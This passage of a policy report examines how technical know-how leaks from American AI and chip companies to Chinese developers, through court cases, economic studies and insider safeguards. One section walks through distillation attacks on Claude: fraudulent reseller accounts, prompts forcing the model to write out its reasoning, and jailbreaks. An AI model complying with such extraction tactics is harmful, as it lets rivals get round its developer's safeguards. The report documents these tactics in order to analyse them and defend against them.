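Nobody has measured the ratio. A ratio of four seems plausible, and ten is possible given how open many laboratories are. A ratio of 32 would require universities to miss or ignore nearly every theft that a company would catch. Companies therefore probably suffer most trade secret thefts in the legal sense, although their real share may be well below 97%.

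This does not mean that companies are more careless, since they also hold most of the secrets.

The total number of thefts is even less certain. In Breaking Defense, Eftimiades asked whether his 595 cases were 90% or 10% of the real total, which would make that total about 660 or almost 6,000. The spies he knows about may also be the careless ones, since 54 of the 274 cases in his 2018 collection involved no real attempt at concealment. However, a low detection rate does not by itself distort the comparison between companies and universities. If the authorities miss 90% of thefts from both, the shares stay the same.

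### Whom prosecutors charge

Prosecutors cannot bring every case they hear about. Lam wrote that they ideally choose the most important cases with the strongest evidence. A campaign like the China Initiative, Lam argued, reverses this by creating an expectation of more cases. When the initiative began, John Demers, a senior Justice Department official, told the country's chief federal prosecutors that one case each would be "great" and two "very impressive".

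Kim found large ethnic disparities in who faced charges and what happened to them. People of Chinese descent were 16% of defendants from 1996 to 2008 and a majority from 2009 onward. Court records generally do not give defendants' race, so he inferred it from their names.

| Outcome | Western names | Asian names, including Chinese | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conviction, or only for false statements or similar offences | 11% | 26% | 25% |
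| Denied bail | 1.6% | 7.5% | 8.2% |
| Average sentence after conviction | 12 months | 23 months | 27 months |
| Justice Department issued a press release about the charges | 51% | 80% | 83% |

The sentencing gap is the hardest to interpret. Kim could not control for the seriousness of the crimes, and defendants with Asian names may have stolen more valuable secrets. Judges could also worry more that defendants with foreign ties will flee, although only one of the 249 defendants released on bail did.

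More serious crimes would not explain why more of the prosecutions failed. Prosecutors may have charged people with Asian names on weaker evidence. Cases with a foreign link may also be harder to prove, because witnesses and records are abroad. Kim describes the defendants in the first row as possibly innocent or falsely accused, but he accepts that prosecutors sometimes drop a case for other reasons, such as losing the right to use key evidence.

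He also left out 17 defendants who were abroad when charged, all but one of Chinese descent. Counting all 17 as guilty would still leave the rate for Asian names about twice that for Western names. His earlier study of cases from 1997 to 2015, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018), found a similar gap and considered benign explanations for the disparities.

At an April 2025 hearing in the Google case, Judge Vince Chhabria said he suspected that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a country other than China. He was commenting on the decision to prosecute, not on whether Ding was guilty.

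If prosecutors are quicker to act when China is involved, criminal cases will exaggerate how often secrets go there. Even so, 42% of the defendants Kim studied had allegedly stolen for an American person or business, and 46% for someone in China. Lists compiled from official announcements will be more skewed than court records. If prosecutors charged 100 people with Chinese names and 100 with Western names, then at the rates in the table, press releases would cover 83 of the first group and 51 of the second. Chinese names would make up 62% of a list drawn from those releases, compared with 50% of the people charged.

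The effect on the split between companies and universities is less obvious. The China Initiative drew investigators' attention to campuses, which should have increased the number of university cases. Only two of the 23 academics faced an economic espionage charge, which may suggest that trade secret theft is uncommon at universities. But many of these investigations compared grant applications with foreign posts and funding, which can reveal a hidden job in Beijing without revealing whether anyone copied a file.

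## Economic studies of what stolen secrets are worth

Counting cases gives equal weight to the unused documents Ding stole and the stolen Samsung process recipe, which may have helped build a major memory maker. Economists have tried to measure the effects of such thefts directly. Their best evidence comes from East Germany, because the files of the Stasi, its secret police and intelligence service, record what its informants took from the West and when.

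### East Germany's stolen technology

Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* that without industrial espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. They measured total factor productivity, which is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. For example, if East Germany's productivity was 35% of West Germany's, it would have been about 30% without the espionage.

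The Stasi database contains 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from nearly 3,000 informants. Stasi staff tagged each piece with a date, a source and keywords such as "microelectronics". In their 2017 working paper, also called *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 pieces to 16 industries. They then tested whether industries that received more information over three years caught up more with West Germany in the next three. They controlled for patent applications in both countries and for how far behind each East German industry already was.

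The industries that received more information caught up faster, but the Stasi might have sent spies to industries that were about to advance anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson predicted the flow of information from where informants already worked in 1970, before the Stasi could have known which industries would do well later. They also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. The files do not record why these informants stopped, but they may have retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the simple comparison.

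As a further check, the study compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that did not receive the Stasi's information. If unusual events in West German industry had produced the result, those countries should also have appeared to catch up with West Germany, but they did not.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2017 version implied that East Germany's relative productivity would have been about 6% lower without espionage, less than half the published figure. It estimated the benefit at €4.6 billion for 1988, while the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) put the published estimate at roughly €10 billion a year. Both sums are far more than the foreign intelligence service's reported operating budget of about 31 million East and West German marks combined, though that figure may leave out much of the cost.

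#### Few items mattered, and the thief did less research

Most of what the informants sent was probably of little use. The Stasi graded about 40% of the items and rated only 2.8% of those "very valuable". In the 2017 estimates, the "very valuable" items had by far the largest effect per item, while items graded "valuable" or "average" had no detectable effect. But low-graded items seemed to help a little, so the grades were an imperfect guide.

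Espionage also displaced East Germany's own research. An industry with a typical increase in stolen information later filed about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros of output, a large drop compared with the average of 0.31, though patents are only a rough measure of research. In the study's simulation, East Germany would have done more of its own research if it had not spied, and this would have made up for roughly a quarter of the productivity lost by not spying.

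The productivity gap between the two countries narrowed because East Germany improved, with no measurable harm to West German productivity growth. Companies in the two countries sold mostly in separate markets, so a better East German computer took few customers from Siemens.

#### What carries over to AI

The finding about quality probably applies to AI, where one training method could be worth more than thousands of routine documents.

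East Germany's situation was unusual in other ways. A Western trade embargo cut its companies off from many products and machines, so they had few legal ways to get the knowledge that the Stasi stole. A Chinese AI developer can read published papers, download open models and hire people who have worked in California, so a theft adds less. The Stasi also had a system for getting information to people who could use it, whereas Ding had to look for investors by himself. State companies sent the Stasi lists of the technology they wanted, and it had a branch office inside the optics maker Carl Zeiss Jena.

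*Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, treats the East German result as a ceiling on what a country is likely to gain from economic espionage, because conditions there were so favourable. That is reasonable for the average industry but less so for AI, where a single stolen file can now contain a complete working model, which is more than any informant's report on West German manufacturing could provide.

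### Losses at American companies

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) is the most extensive recent study, and it focuses on the victims. It covers 164 publicly reported attempts by insiders or hackers to steal proprietary information from companies, mostly between 1995 and 2024. The thieves succeeded in 126 cases, and China was the intended beneficiary in 129. Chipmaking was the most frequent target. Two studies from 2024, which examined innovation and stock market value, covered 52 and 72 incidents.

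Kao and Tadepalli compared each victim with other companies in the same narrow industry, before and after the theft began. Within five years, victims' revenue was about 40% below what the comparison predicted. Sales did not necessarily fall by 40%, since a victim that shrank by 10% while similar companies grew by 50% would also end up 40% behind them. Research spending fell by a similar amount, but more slowly, and the estimate is less certain.

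If thieves simply chose companies that were heading for trouble, revenue should also have fallen after the 38 failed attempts. It did not, and the difference in revenue between successful and failed thefts was statistically significant. The difference in research spending was not. The paper acknowledges that companies that stop thieves may also be better run, so this comparison reduces but does not remove the possibility that the revenue losses had other causes.

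An average loss of 40% is hard to apply to a company like Google, whose data centre documents relate to one part of a very large business. The losses were concentrated in cases where victims claimed high damages and were greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that technology in research-heavy industries goes out of date quickly anyway. By that reasoning, an AI company would usually lose less from a theft than the average victim in their data. The sample also includes only thefts that became public, which may be the most damaging ones.

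The study also found that ten years after the first successful theft in an industry, US exports of the affected products were about 40% lower than the comparison predicted, and world exports were about 10% lower. Chinese exports did not show a matching gain, but they rose even in industries where the thefts had failed, so it is hard to say what would have happened without espionage. A Chinese company might also use a stolen process to replace imports at home, which would not appear in export figures.

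East Germany gained from stolen secrets, and the theft did not measurably hurt West Germany. American companies seem to have lost from theft, but no gain for China is visible. One likely reason for the difference is that American and Chinese companies now compete for the same customers. Another is that the recipients are hard to study, because only 27 of the 164 cases involved a suspect company with publicly traded shares, and many thieves meant to start their own business or supply a small one.

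The victims changed little afterwards. They did not patent less with inventors in China, leave the Chinese market or hire fewer Chinese science and engineering graduates of American universities. The number of Asian scientists at these companies fell by 50%, compared with 30% for other scientists, but the difference was only marginally significant. Kao and Tadepalli think better offers elsewhere are a more likely explanation than discrimination by employers.

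### Where the $600 billion figure comes from

Politicians and journalists often quote a much larger estimate for the whole United States. The IP Commission's *The Theft of American Intellectual Property* (2017) put the annual cost at between $225 billion and $600 billion. The commission was a private, bipartisan group of former officials, executives and academics. The estimate's published components add up as follows.

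| Component | Low estimate | High estimate | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | $29 billion | 20% of $143 billion in sales, assuming the rest displaced no genuine purchases |
| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion | 0.1% of US GDP |
| Trade secret theft | $180 billion | $540 billion | 1% to 3% of US GDP |
| Total | $227 billion | $587 billion | |

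Trade secrets make up 79% of the low total and 92% of the high one, so both depend mostly on the range of 1% to 3%. The commission took that range from a 2014 report by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe.org, a non-profit that helps companies protect intellectual property.

PwC and CREATe.org arrived at the range by using estimates of other illicit activity as a proxy, rather than by adding up thefts. Their announcement, *PwC and CREATe.org Launch Report Assessing the Economic Impact of Trade Secret Theft*, lists occupational fraud, tax evasion, copyright infringement, software piracy and corruption among these activities. Passman (2014), who headed CREATe.org, told a Senate committee that they had also looked at black markets. In an interview for GE's *Companies Mobilizing Against Trade Secret Theft*, Passman called the estimate reasonable but accepted that national losses are hard to measure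 accurately.

The calculation is weak because nobody has shown that trade secret theft is about as common or as costly as tax evasion. It would give the same answer if the theft were ten times smaller. *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (China IPR, 2019) quotes the economist Stephen Roach calling the evidence "flimsy" and notes that the White House repeated the trade secret figure. A UK government review of research on trade secrets also cited the figure, as an industry estimate.

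The IP Commission also mentioned a US intelligence official's estimate that economic espionage through hacking costs $400 billion a year, and said it had found no evidence against that figure. This is weak support, since there is little good evidence of any kind on the total.

*Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* reports a far smaller figure based on legal settlements, which imply annual losses of about 0.0005% of US GDP, or $100 million. This is surely too low, because many thefts go undetected or never lead to a settlement. But the bottom of the PwC and CREATe.org range is 2,000 times as large a share of GDP, and neither method shows where the true figure lies between the two estimates.

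No one can split the national total into losses from AI companies, other companies and universities, because it contains no list of victims. An analyst could divide it in proportion to each group's share of the economy, but that would assume that all groups lose secrets at the same rate. The total also does not separate secrets that went to China from those that went to local competitors.

### Three ways to value one secret

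Estimating the cost of a single theft is easier, but the answer depends on what one measures. Suppose an AI company spends $40 million developing a training method and expects $100 million in profit from it. An employee takes the method to a competitor abroad, which wins some of the company's customers and reduces that profit to $70 million. The competitor would have spent $25 million developing the method on its own, but spends only $10 million adapting the stolen version.

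| Measure | Competitor uses the method | Police stop the employee in time |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's lost profit | $30 million | $0 |
| Cost of developing it | $40 million | $40 million |
| Thief's saving | $15 million | $0 |

Lost profit comes closest to the harm the owner suffers, but it requires an estimate of what the owner would have earned without the theft, as Korean prosecutors made for Samsung. The cost of development is easier to find in a company's accounts, but it can be a poor guide to value, since an engineer might find a valuable trick in an afternoon and an expensive project might produce nothing useful. The thief's saving measures what the recipient gained, which may be more or less than the owner lost.

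A court that looks for the owner's actual loss will find little of it in the second column, even though the employee committed the same crime. This helps explain why Ding and Zhang each had to pay less than $200,000 in restitution.

Officials who speak of national harm are counting losses to the country as a whole, which can be larger or smaller than the owner's loss. Suppose that, when the employee in the example copied the method, there was a 5% chance that foreign companies would use it to take $2 billion of profit from the rest of the American AI industry. The expected harm to those other companies was $100 million, none of which the owner could claim in court. If the employee had instead gone to another American company, the national harm would have been smaller than the owner's loss, because much of the $30 million the owner lost would have become that company's profit.

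Penalties can look small even when a foreign company does use a secret. Lyons (2026), in *Stealth Stealing*, testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, cited two cases:

- The American memory maker Micron estimated its losses from the theft of its manufacturing process at up to $8.75 billion. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC paid a criminal fine of $60 million.
- American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value after its Chinese customer Sinovel obtained its wind turbine software. The penalty for Sinovel was $59 million.

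Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded a group that fights economic espionage, was arguing for tougher laws, and the loss figures need careful interpretation. Micron's figure is its own upper estimate. American Superconductor's value fell partly because it lost a major customer: Sinovel, which had provided over 70% of its revenue, stopped accepting shipments and paying its bills. The theft probably made it easier for Sinovel to leave, so it is hard to separate the effect of the theft from that of losing the customer.

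Company accounts do not reliably show losses from stolen secrets. Lyons explained that US accounting rules require companies to report such losses only if they are probable and can be estimated, and that these losses rarely meet both conditions. It can also take years for a competitor to turn a stolen design into a product. Lyons expects the effects of the Google theft to appear later, as cheap Chinese products. This assumes that Ding's documents reached someone in China.

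### Absorptive capacity

Economists call the skill, equipment and money needed to use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity", which CXMT had and Ding's start-up lacked. Suppose a stolen training method cuts computing costs by 10%. It would save $50 million a year for a company that spends $500 million a year on training, but only $10,000 for a start-up that can afford to spend just $100,000.

The East German data support this idea. In the 2017 estimates, stolen information helped most in the industries where East Germany's productivity was closest to West Germany's. In the quarter of cases where East Germany was furthest behind, the effect was less than a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Presumably, engineers who already understood a technology could use a new document, while others lacked the machines or experience to do so.

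This casts some doubt on the study's estimate for computers and electronics. West German productivity in that industry was about five times East Germany's in 1989, and Glitz and Meyersson calculated that the ratio would have been 6.6 without espionage. Their calculation applies the average effect to an industry where the gap was wide, so it may overstate how much the stolen information helped.

According to *Industrial Espionage* (2017), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post about the East German research, Soviet industry also often struggled to use what its spies obtained, and stolen technology frequently led to dead ends.

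China's leading AI developers are much better placed to use stolen secrets. Their models show that they have engineers who could understand a stolen training method, though limited access to advanced chips may restrict how widely they could use it. But a developer that can use a method immediately may also be close to discovering it. If the company in the example would have found the method on its own in six months, the theft would save it $25 million in total, instead of $50 million a year indefinitely. A less advanced recipient would keep the advantage for longer but could do less with it.

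## Other routes out of AI companies: copied outputs, hacking and hiring

A foreign AI developer can catch up without an insider copying files for it, by training its models on an American model's answers, breaking into a company's network, hiring experienced people, reading published research or finding the same methods itself. Copying a model's answers and hacking both take something from a company, so the claim that know-how leaks from companies is broader than the claim that insiders steal it. The charges against staff at Google, Apple and OpenAI are evidence of insider theft. For language models, there is now more public evidence of copying answers through customer accounts than of insider theft, although nobody has measured how much the copying helped.

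### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. A competitor can do the same from outside, using only the access that a paying customer has:

1. The competitor opens accounts with the teacher's developer or buys access from a reseller.
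2. It writes large numbers of prompts about the skill it wants, such as fixing faults in software.
3. It collects the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them.
4. It throws away the bad ones, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
5. It trains the student on the rest.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In step 5, the training software compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's text. The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If training raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.8, the penalty falls from about 1.6 to about 0.2. After enough examples, the student tends to answer similar questions much as the teacher would.

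The reasoning is valuable because it gives the student model a method to imitate and can run to thousands of tokens, while a final answer may be only a few. The teacher model can also grade the student's own answers, and the student learns from those grades through reinforcement learning.

Distillation doesn't reveal the teacher's weights, training code or unpublished methods. The competitor also needs a capable model to start from. Training one takes many chips and trillions of tokens of text, whereas US security agencies describe the copied material as billions of tokens. Distillation therefore probably helps most in the later stages of training, when a model that already handles language learns to write software, use tools and work through problems.

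### Anthropic's figures

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a second report in September, Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese developers and gave much higher figures, which appear in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), a Spanish-language news report.

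| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers got access through resellers that run large networks of false accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

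Some of the DeepSeek prompts reported in February asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Between May and July, operators linked to Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, forcing Claude to show its reasoning before it answered. At their peak, they sent almost three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic said Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models. Apart from distillation, Alibaba also allegedly used Claude to help build its training infrastructure.

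Anthropic's evidence is fairly specific. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and details of other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is hard to explain as ordinary use. But the February post described the evidence without including the logs, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's reading of them. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports chip export controls, and it argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for those controls.

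The totals count exchanges and don't measure how much anyone benefited from them. The four September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, almost 12 times the February total, but they cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at finding the traffic. Moonshot also used some of the traffic to serve its own customers. Over ten days, it forwarded about 300,000 of their requests to Claude and showed the customers the answers without telling them that they were not using Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot could have trained on those answers as well.

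### Washington's accusations and the replies

The White House made a similar accusation on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to federal agencies that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that the memo described proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions.

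The memo promised that the government would share information with AI companies and help coordinate their defences. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill to name the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The IAPS policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* argued that the White House still needed specific ways to hold copiers accountable and a policy on their access to advanced chips.

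In September three US security agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and judges that the Chinese government probably knew about it. The advisory also lists the American models that each company supposedly copied, but parts of the list are hard to accept as written:

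- DeepSeek supposedly distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Several of the 12 did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Later versions of R1 and V3 might explain some of them, but Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after the stated period had ended.
- Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released that model's weights for anyone to download and adapt, so Moonshot did not need a false account to use it.
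- Moonshot supposedly took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. An overview in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report, mentions only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Infobae describes Zhipu trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and giving up. If that was the one case, Anthropic's report does not support the agencies' claim about Moonshot.

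These problems make the advisory an unreliable guide to which model helped train which. They weaken the basic accusation much less, because Anthropic traced the accounts of five of the six companies separately and in more detail, either before the advisory came out or within days of it.

The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, called the advisory a "deliberate attack on China’s development and progress in the AI industry". The statement addresses American motives but not the account records. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly attributed the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially its open models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*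 reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their advances.

Others besides Chinese companies have learned from American models' outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that some prominent early research on reasoning models built on Google's Gemini. Signs of distillation in a model are therefore not proof of wrongdoing, although the fact that others use distillation does not excuse using false accounts.

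Whether distillation amounts to trade secret theft is also uncertain. The agencies accuse the companies of breaking terms of use, which is normally a matter of contract. A developer that sells its model's answers to the public cannot easily claim they are secret, and American trade secret law permits reverse engineering. A claim over the hidden reasoning would be stronger, because Anthropic tries to conceal it and the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret.

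### Break-ins

In the best-known intrusion into an AI company, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and copied details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after OpenAI had told its staff. OpenAI had not told the public or the FBI, because the hacker took no customer or partner data and the company believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

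No public account describes the stolen messages in enough detail to judge their value, and nobody has linked them to another company's model. The delay matters more for anyone counting leaks. A leading AI company kept a theft of technical information private for over a year, so a lack of announcements is weak evidence that no thefts have happened.

The word "breach" is also used for incidents that leak no technology. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had exported data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers. The data included some customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. The attacker did not enter OpenAI's own systems or obtain customers' conversations, passwords or access keys. A rival developer could not have used the exported data to train a model.

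Hackers have taken more from chip companies. Nvidia confirmed in March 2022 that hackers had taken employees' login details and some proprietary information. The group responsible, Lapsus$, said it had a terabyte of data and published part of it. If that figure is accurate, the group copied nearly as much data as the compressed weights of Kimi K3 take up. This suggests that a weight file's size alone does little to protect it, though it doesn't show that the hackers could have reached a well-guarded one.

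Hacking is harder to measure than distillation, because a company that distills a model has to send it questions repeatedly, and the model's developer can search its own records for the pattern. A skilled intruder needs to succeed only once and has a strong incentive to erase the traces. The lack of any confirmed theft of model weights is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

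A company can also get know-how by hiring people who already have it. The best public data concern DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. In a June 2026 update, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution examined the careers of 356 researchers behind the company's seven main papers.

The study found affiliations for 271 DeepSeek researchers. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Only 80 had ever held an American affiliation, and most of those 80 now work in China. The earlier version of the study, Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), found that 63% of the researchers with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

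More than half of the researchers with known careers therefore had no American job from which to bring secrets. The share was lower among the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten of whom had purely Chinese careers, so experience abroad may matter more among the company's core researchers than the total suggests. The 80 researchers with American affiliations also had the most-cited work, averaging 4,108 citations each, though citations measure academic influence rather than contributions to a particular model.

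An affiliation can be a doctorate, a visiting post or a job where someone gained ordinary skills, so it is not evidence of a leak. Johnston and Zegart write that these researchers carried home methods learned inside the American research system. Universities make up much of that system, so companies are not obviously the main source of leakage by this route.

The study covers only DeepSeek, which may be unusual. It also does not capture informal contact, such as a former classmate at an American company explaining why a training run failed. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that Chinese progress depends on a stream of engineers returning from California.

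### Published research and independent work

DeepSeek's researchers could read the same papers as everyone else, and Chinese developers now publish a good deal themselves. Moonshot released a technical report and some of the software it uses to run models efficiently along with Kimi K3's weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot says the model's new architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. A model's answers do not reveal how its developer built it, so distillation cannot copy an architecture.

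K3 was probably the result of both copying and original work. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude was part of its success but "nothing close to the whole story". K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, which explains many of its gains, and a preliminary estimate of its general ability fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If data from Fable 5 had transformed K3, we would expect it to be above the trend. But the earlier models on the trend may also have relied on distillation, which would weaken this argument.

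The timing also limits what Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Fable 5 had been available for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July. That was long enough to collect examples for the last stage of training, but almost certainly too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch.

### What the gap between models can show

China's best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, which people often take as a sign of theft. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day while no better open-weight model appeared.

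Other tests give different answers:

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, general ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
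| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber ability | 4–7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a cyber gap about twice Raschka's figure for general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the cyber gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The gap may be smaller on public tests because developers trained their models for them, with or without using a teacher model's outputs.

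Release dates also distort the comparison. If an open-weight developer reaches a given ability *L* days after a closed one, and the closed developer waits *c* days to release its model while the open-weight developer waits *o* days, the measured gap is *L* + *o* − *c*. For example, if the true lag is 180 days, the closed developer waits 120 days and the open-weight developer waits 30, the measured gap is only 90 days. Raschka accepts that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

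Knowing exactly how far a developer trails would not be enough to identify the cause. Moonshot could be 93 days behind because it stole Anthropic's code, distilled Claude, hired the right people or did the same research three months later. A developer that started late but has worked at the leader's pace ever since would also stay a fixed distance behind. Amazon can hire in the same American labour market as the leaders, yet its best open-weight model trails Moonshot's by about three months, so easy access to American engineers does not by itself determine how far behind a developer is.

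A change in the gap after a route is blocked would be more informative. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had left copiers with around 90 to 99% less data. The defences mainly restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic says they wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate use, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If Chinese developers depended heavily on that reasoning, their progress should slow once they run out of older data.

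Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap might widen to nine months. But the United States had also tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Zhipu reportedly delayed new models because it could not get enough chips. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell how much each restriction contributed. Kimi K3.1 Pro has shown no slowdown so far. It was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 for K3, but Moonshot may have gathered its training data before the defences took effect.

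### The routes compared

| Route | What leaves | Is it lawful? | How well documented? | Do research security rules reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by insiders | Files, designs, code and remembered secrets | No | Well, in court records; but no proven use of stolen material in a Chinese frontier model | Only through disclosure by staff on federal research awards |
| Distillation | A model's answers and sometimes its reasoning | Lawful with permission; false accounts break contracts and may break other laws | Detailed company figures and a US government advisory; benefit unknown | No |
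| Hacking | Potentially anything on the network, including weights | No | Poorly; companies may not detect or disclose it | Not at companies; large university programmes must include cybersecurity |
| Hiring | Skill and experience, sometimes with secrets | Usually | Well for DeepSeek's researchers, less well elsewhere | Only through disclosure of foreign ties while someone works on a federal award |
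| Published research | Methods, code and some weights | Yes | Very well | No; US policy deliberately leaves most of it open |
| Independent invention | Nothing | Yes | Partly, through developers' own papers | No |

On present evidence, insider theft is probably a minor route for China's language model developers. Distillation has given them immediately usable material, and they can also draw on many researchers trained in China. This ranking is less certain than the number of exchanges suggests, because a single stolen training method could be worth more than millions of copied answers and might never be discovered. It also applies only to language models, since memory chips can't be distilled. In the Samsung cases, people who knew the process mattered far more.

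Extending disclosure rules to every engineer at Anthropic would not have affected the accounts described in its reports, because customers using false identities opened them. These customers had no American employer or funding agency to disclose anything to.

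## Which safeguards would have stopped the known thefts

A company has more control over its own staff than over customers who use false identities. The criminal cases provide a way to test the usual protections against insiders. Such a test overstates how well a safeguard works, because a thief who knew about it might have used another method. The Samsung engineer surnamed Park, for example, allegedly copied a recipe by hand to avoid detection.

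### Five controls tested on the cases

The table assumes that the allegations in untried cases are true.

| Safeguard | Probably prevents | Shortens or shrinks | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | The TSMC photographs, if staff could not open the files off site | Ding's and Wang's collections | Chen; Park |
| Transfer controls | Ding's uploads and Chen's backup, if they block personal accounts and drives | Zhang's downloads | Photographs of screens; Park's notes |
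| Matching badge and network location | None | Ding's last weeks at Google | All the others |
| Rooms without outside devices | Chen's photographs; the phone processor photographs | Ding's collection, if the most sensitive files stayed in the room | Park's notes |
| Exit review | None | The time Wang and Ding had before discovery | The TSMC leak, which went through serving staff |

Narrower access would have helped most at Google, where over 160,000 people could open many of the documents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ding's job was to develop software that let GPUs work efficiently, so he had less obvious need for the internal specifications of Google's own TPU chips, which made up three of the seven categories of secrets. But narrower access would still have left him with the GPU material, which was probably the easiest to use elsewhere.

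Apple had already restricted access to its car project, but Chen was one of the people with access. Limiting when employees had access might have worked better than giving it to fewer people. Zhang made most of his suspicious downloads while on paternity leave, so suspending his access during leave would have prevented them. At TSMC, the engineers logged in from restaurants and homes, so a ban on opening 2-nanometre files off site would have stopped that method.

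Monitoring transfers is harder because honest employees move so many files. Google has six million transfers a day, so a rule that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce 600 false alarms daily. Ding's largest known batch in the first wave was only 129 files. Comparing employees with their own past behaviour works better against a rushed theft. Zhang's activity in one Apple database on 28 and 29 April 2018 was about 300 times his earlier daily average, so it could have triggered an automatic alert two days before he resigned. Such an alert would have done less against someone who copied a few files each week.

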